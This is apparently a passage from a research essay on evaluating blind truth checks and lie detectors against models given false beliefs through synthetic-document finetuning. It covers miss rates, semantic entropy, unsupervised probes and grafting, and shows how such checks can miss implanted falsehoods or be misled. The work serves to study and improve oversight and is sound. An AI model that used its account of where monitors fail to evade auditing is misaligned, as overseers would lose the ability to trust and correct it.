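If true beliefs pass the check 90% of the time, a pass is good evidence that a belief is true when the check misses 10% of false beliefs. A pass barely changes the probability when the check misses 80%, and the result provides no evidence when it misses 90%, because false beliefs then pass as often as true ones.

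A pass can even count slightly against a claim. If 95% of false beliefs in some class pass and only 90% of true ones do, a pass lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 49%. This could happen with false news events, because the synthetic documents describe the event consistently, while the model's training data on a real but obscure event may be patchy.

Most of what a good model says about familiar subjects is true, so assuming even odds is often too pessimistic. If 90% of the claims are true and the miss rate is 80%, a pass raises the probability that a claim is true only from 90% to 91%. Out of 1,000 claims, 90 of the 900 true ones and 20 of the 100 false ones would fail the check, so only 18% of the failed claims would be false. An overseer might still want to look at those 110 claims first, but couldn't treat the other 890 as verified.

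### Blind checks on SDF models

Nobody appears to have published the direct experiment, which would run a check without access to the truth on SDF models and count how many implanted falsehoods pass. The existing evidence comes from ordinary errors or from tests whose graders had access to the implanted fact, so it only supports predictions about how the usual blind checks would do.

Semantic entropy would probably catch only facts that the model had half learned. Its formula is

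H = −∑ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of sampled answers with meaning c. If 12 of 15 answers put the oven at 450°F and three at 350°F, H is 0.50. If all 15 say 450°F, H is 0, as it would be for a fact the model knows well. Tan and colleagues found roughly this pattern in ordinary errors.

They also tested a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as a score. On self-consistent errors, this method had a 53% to 75% chance of ranking a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one. Its performance dropped less than that of semantic entropy, but it was still far from reliable. With SDF models, it may work best on egregious facts, which models sometimes reject when asked to judge them.

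Cross-examination uses a second model to generate follow-up questions and check the answers for contradictions. This would probably work better on a false claim about gravity than on a false news event, but the tester would have to confirm that the second model wasn't using its own knowledge of physics.

Two further methods look for truth without any labelled examples. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes both. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced, fits a probe to pairs of contradictory statements. For a statement x⁺ and its opposite x⁻, it makes the following quantity small across many pairs:

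[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from giving both statements 50%. A probe that gives 0.9 to "cakes bake at 450°F" and 0.1 to its opposite scores 0.01, and so does a probe that gives the reverse, because the formula doesn't favour the true statement. The method therefore has to rely on how the model represents true statements in general, and probes trained with labels already classify most implanted facts as true.

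The other method, internal coherence maximization, labels a whole set of statements at once. It looks for true and false labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can each predict from the other labeled statements. On a set about a false news event, it would probably label the false version true. On a large set about physics, it might label the implanted law false, because dozens of statements about real orbits could outweigh it. Testing this would need only a few SDF models and a list of statements.

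The paper lists "salient non-truth features" among the challenges for such methods: a method may pick out a prominent feature of the statements that is unrelated to their truth. An SDF model is likely to have such a feature because thousands of documents have made a single subject prominent.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, ran a blind measure of consistency on SDF models, but it concerned the models' preferences. They asked each model to choose between two items at a time from a set of 500, and fitted a curve that gives the probability P of preferring one item to another. Their measure is the average of |2P − 1|, multiplied by 100, so it ranges from 0 for a model that chooses at random to 100 for one with completely firm preferences.

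Most of their SDF models had learned behaviours, such as concern for animal welfare, from documents describing them. In Qwen3-14B, the measure fell from 65.3 to 33.4, roughly equivalent to going from preferring one item to another 83% of the time to preferring it 67% of the time. In Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 84.8 to 41.6. The items were not questions about what the documents had taught, so the loss of consistency was a side effect of the training.

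### How the test can mislead

A consistency check could pick up that side effect and appear to detect falsehood. If the implanted true facts fail the check nearly as often as the false ones, it is mostly detecting the training.

Nutter and colleagues also offer a way to reduce the damage, which they call grafting. Researchers usually apply SDF after the second stage of training, which turns a model into a chatbot. Grafting instead trains the model on the documents before that stage, then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished chatbot. In a test with five false claims on Qwen3-14B, grafting avoided 85% of the loss in preference consistency that ordinary SDF caused. It implanted the claims a little less strongly, scoring 82 compared with 93 for ordinary SDF. A tester could run the check on both grafted and ordinary SDF models to see whether the result changes.

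It also helps to put a made-up marker in front of each document, as Slocum and colleagues did. In one of Nutter and colleagues' models, the average probability that an invented thing was real fell from 58.8% to 27.7% with such a marker, but the marker also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach.

Methods that look for what a model learned in training can cause the same confusion. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) tests whether a method can recover implanted facts word for word from five kinds of SDF model. The top grade requires at least five specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the documents. A method could earn that grade on every model without giving any sign that the facts were false.

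Weakly learned facts lower the miss rate. Suppose a tester implants 20 false facts, but the models learn only 12 of them firmly. The check catches all eight weak ones and three of the firm ones. It misses the other nine, so the miss rate is 45% for all 20 facts but 75% for the 12 firm ones. The tester should publish both figures, along with the belief measurements that separate the two groups.

A tester who borrows models from other researchers can't assume someone has already made these measurements. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys openly available models from research on lie detection and auditing, and finds none with strong enough evidence of belief for testing the kind of lie detector it covers.

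Screening for belief can distort the check's miss rate. If the tester keeps only models whose answers to related questions all fit the false fact, and the check then asks similar questions, it will miss nearly everything, because the screening has removed the models the check could have caught. The belief tests and the check therefore need different questions. It also helps to report the miss rate at several levels of belief, which shows whether it rises steadily or only among models with almost perfect belief scores. The unedited model told to pretend belongs in the same comparison.

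The choice of facts alone can change the overall result. Plausible facts are easier to implant, so a tester who drops the failed implants may be left mostly with false news events and conclude that the check is nearly useless. Another tester who prefers striking examples, such as cubic gravity, may conclude that it works well.

Suppose a check misses 30% of egregious facts and 95% of before-cutoff facts. With nine egregious facts and five before-cutoff ones, the overall miss rate is 53%. With five egregious facts and nine before-cutoff ones, it is 72%, although the check hasn't changed. An overseer couldn't use either figure to predict the miss rate in practice, because nobody knows how a model's real misconceptions are spread across such classes. The rates for each class are more useful, since an overseer checking a claim about physics can at least look up the check's miss rate on physics.
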